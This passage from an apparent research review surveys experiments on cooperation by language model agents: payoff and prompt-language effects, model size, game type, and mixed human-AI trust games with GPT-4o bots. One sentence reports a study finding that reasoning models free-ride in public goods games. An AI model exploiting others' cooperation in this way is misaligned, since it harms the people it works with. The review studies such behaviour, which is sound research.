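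The effect of payoff size also depended on the language of the prompt, and was largest in English for four of the five models. Part of this difference may be due to an inconsistency in the Arabic and Chinese prompts, which described penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. The researchers counted uninterpretable replies as defection, whereas Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues would have counted them as cooperation. Such replies were rare in both studies, but a model that often gave them would appear less cooperative under the first rule than under the second.

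### Would stronger models behave differently?

The network experiments used models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several years old, Llama 4 dates from 2025, and Fardnia and colleagues chose small models that are free to use. Several of the commercial models in the payoff study are more recent, but Haiku, Nano and Flash-Lite are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. These results therefore don't establish the limits of what language models can do.

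It is also unclear in which direction stronger models would differ. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters, in six group games. Larger models came slightly closer to the best outcome for the group. On a scale from 0 for the best collective outcome to 1 for the selfish one, a model ten times as large scored about 0.05 lower. Prompting agents to consider what the others were thinking lowered the score by 0.035.

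Some newer models reason in writing before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that such models free-ride in public goods games, but Kumar and colleagues found no difference on average between these models and others. The type of game mattered far more than the size of the model. Play was close to the collective optimum 64% of the time in a game where payoffs depended on the least effort anyone made, but only 2.4% of the time in a public goods game. A cooperation rate from one game is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in another, let alone on a network.

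### People and language models in the same group

Very few experiments have put people and language model agents in the same network to study cooperation. Wang and colleagues paired people with agents, as did Anwar and Georgalos, while Fu and colleagues placed language model bots among simulated people. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) combines people and language models in one experimental society, but it studies how opinions spread. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studies cooperation in groups and finds that labelling partners as AI lowered contributions by only a few tokens, but its bots followed fixed strategies. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls for cooperation research to move beyond pairs.

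The closest experiment to a mixed network is *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues. Each mixed group had ten people and five bots running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Five of the people were investors, and the other five were candidates who competed with the bots for the investors' points. In each round, an investor with 10 points could question two candidates and give the points to one of them. The points then tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate returned part of them to the investor.

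The bots returned about 19 points on average, and the people returned 11 or 12. When investors didn't know which candidates were bots, they chose people and bots about equally often. They also gave people credit for the bots' generosity. By the last round of the first study, they expected people to return 13.7 points, but people returned 9.7.

A second study by the same team, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), compared hidden and disclosed bots in three experiments with 975 people. Investors who could see which candidates were bots chose people 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but 42% in the last five. Disclosure made investors less likely to choose bots at first, but more likely to choose them after learning how much the bots returned.

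The bots' generosity did not noticeably spread to people. Human candidates returned 11.4 points on average in groups with hidden bots and 12.3 in all-human groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment gave reciprocity little opportunity to develop, because the same three players never met twice and the bots received no information about earlier rounds. Researchers would have to give both people and language models lasting neighbours, and let the agents see how those neighbours had behaved, to test whether they reciprocate on a network.
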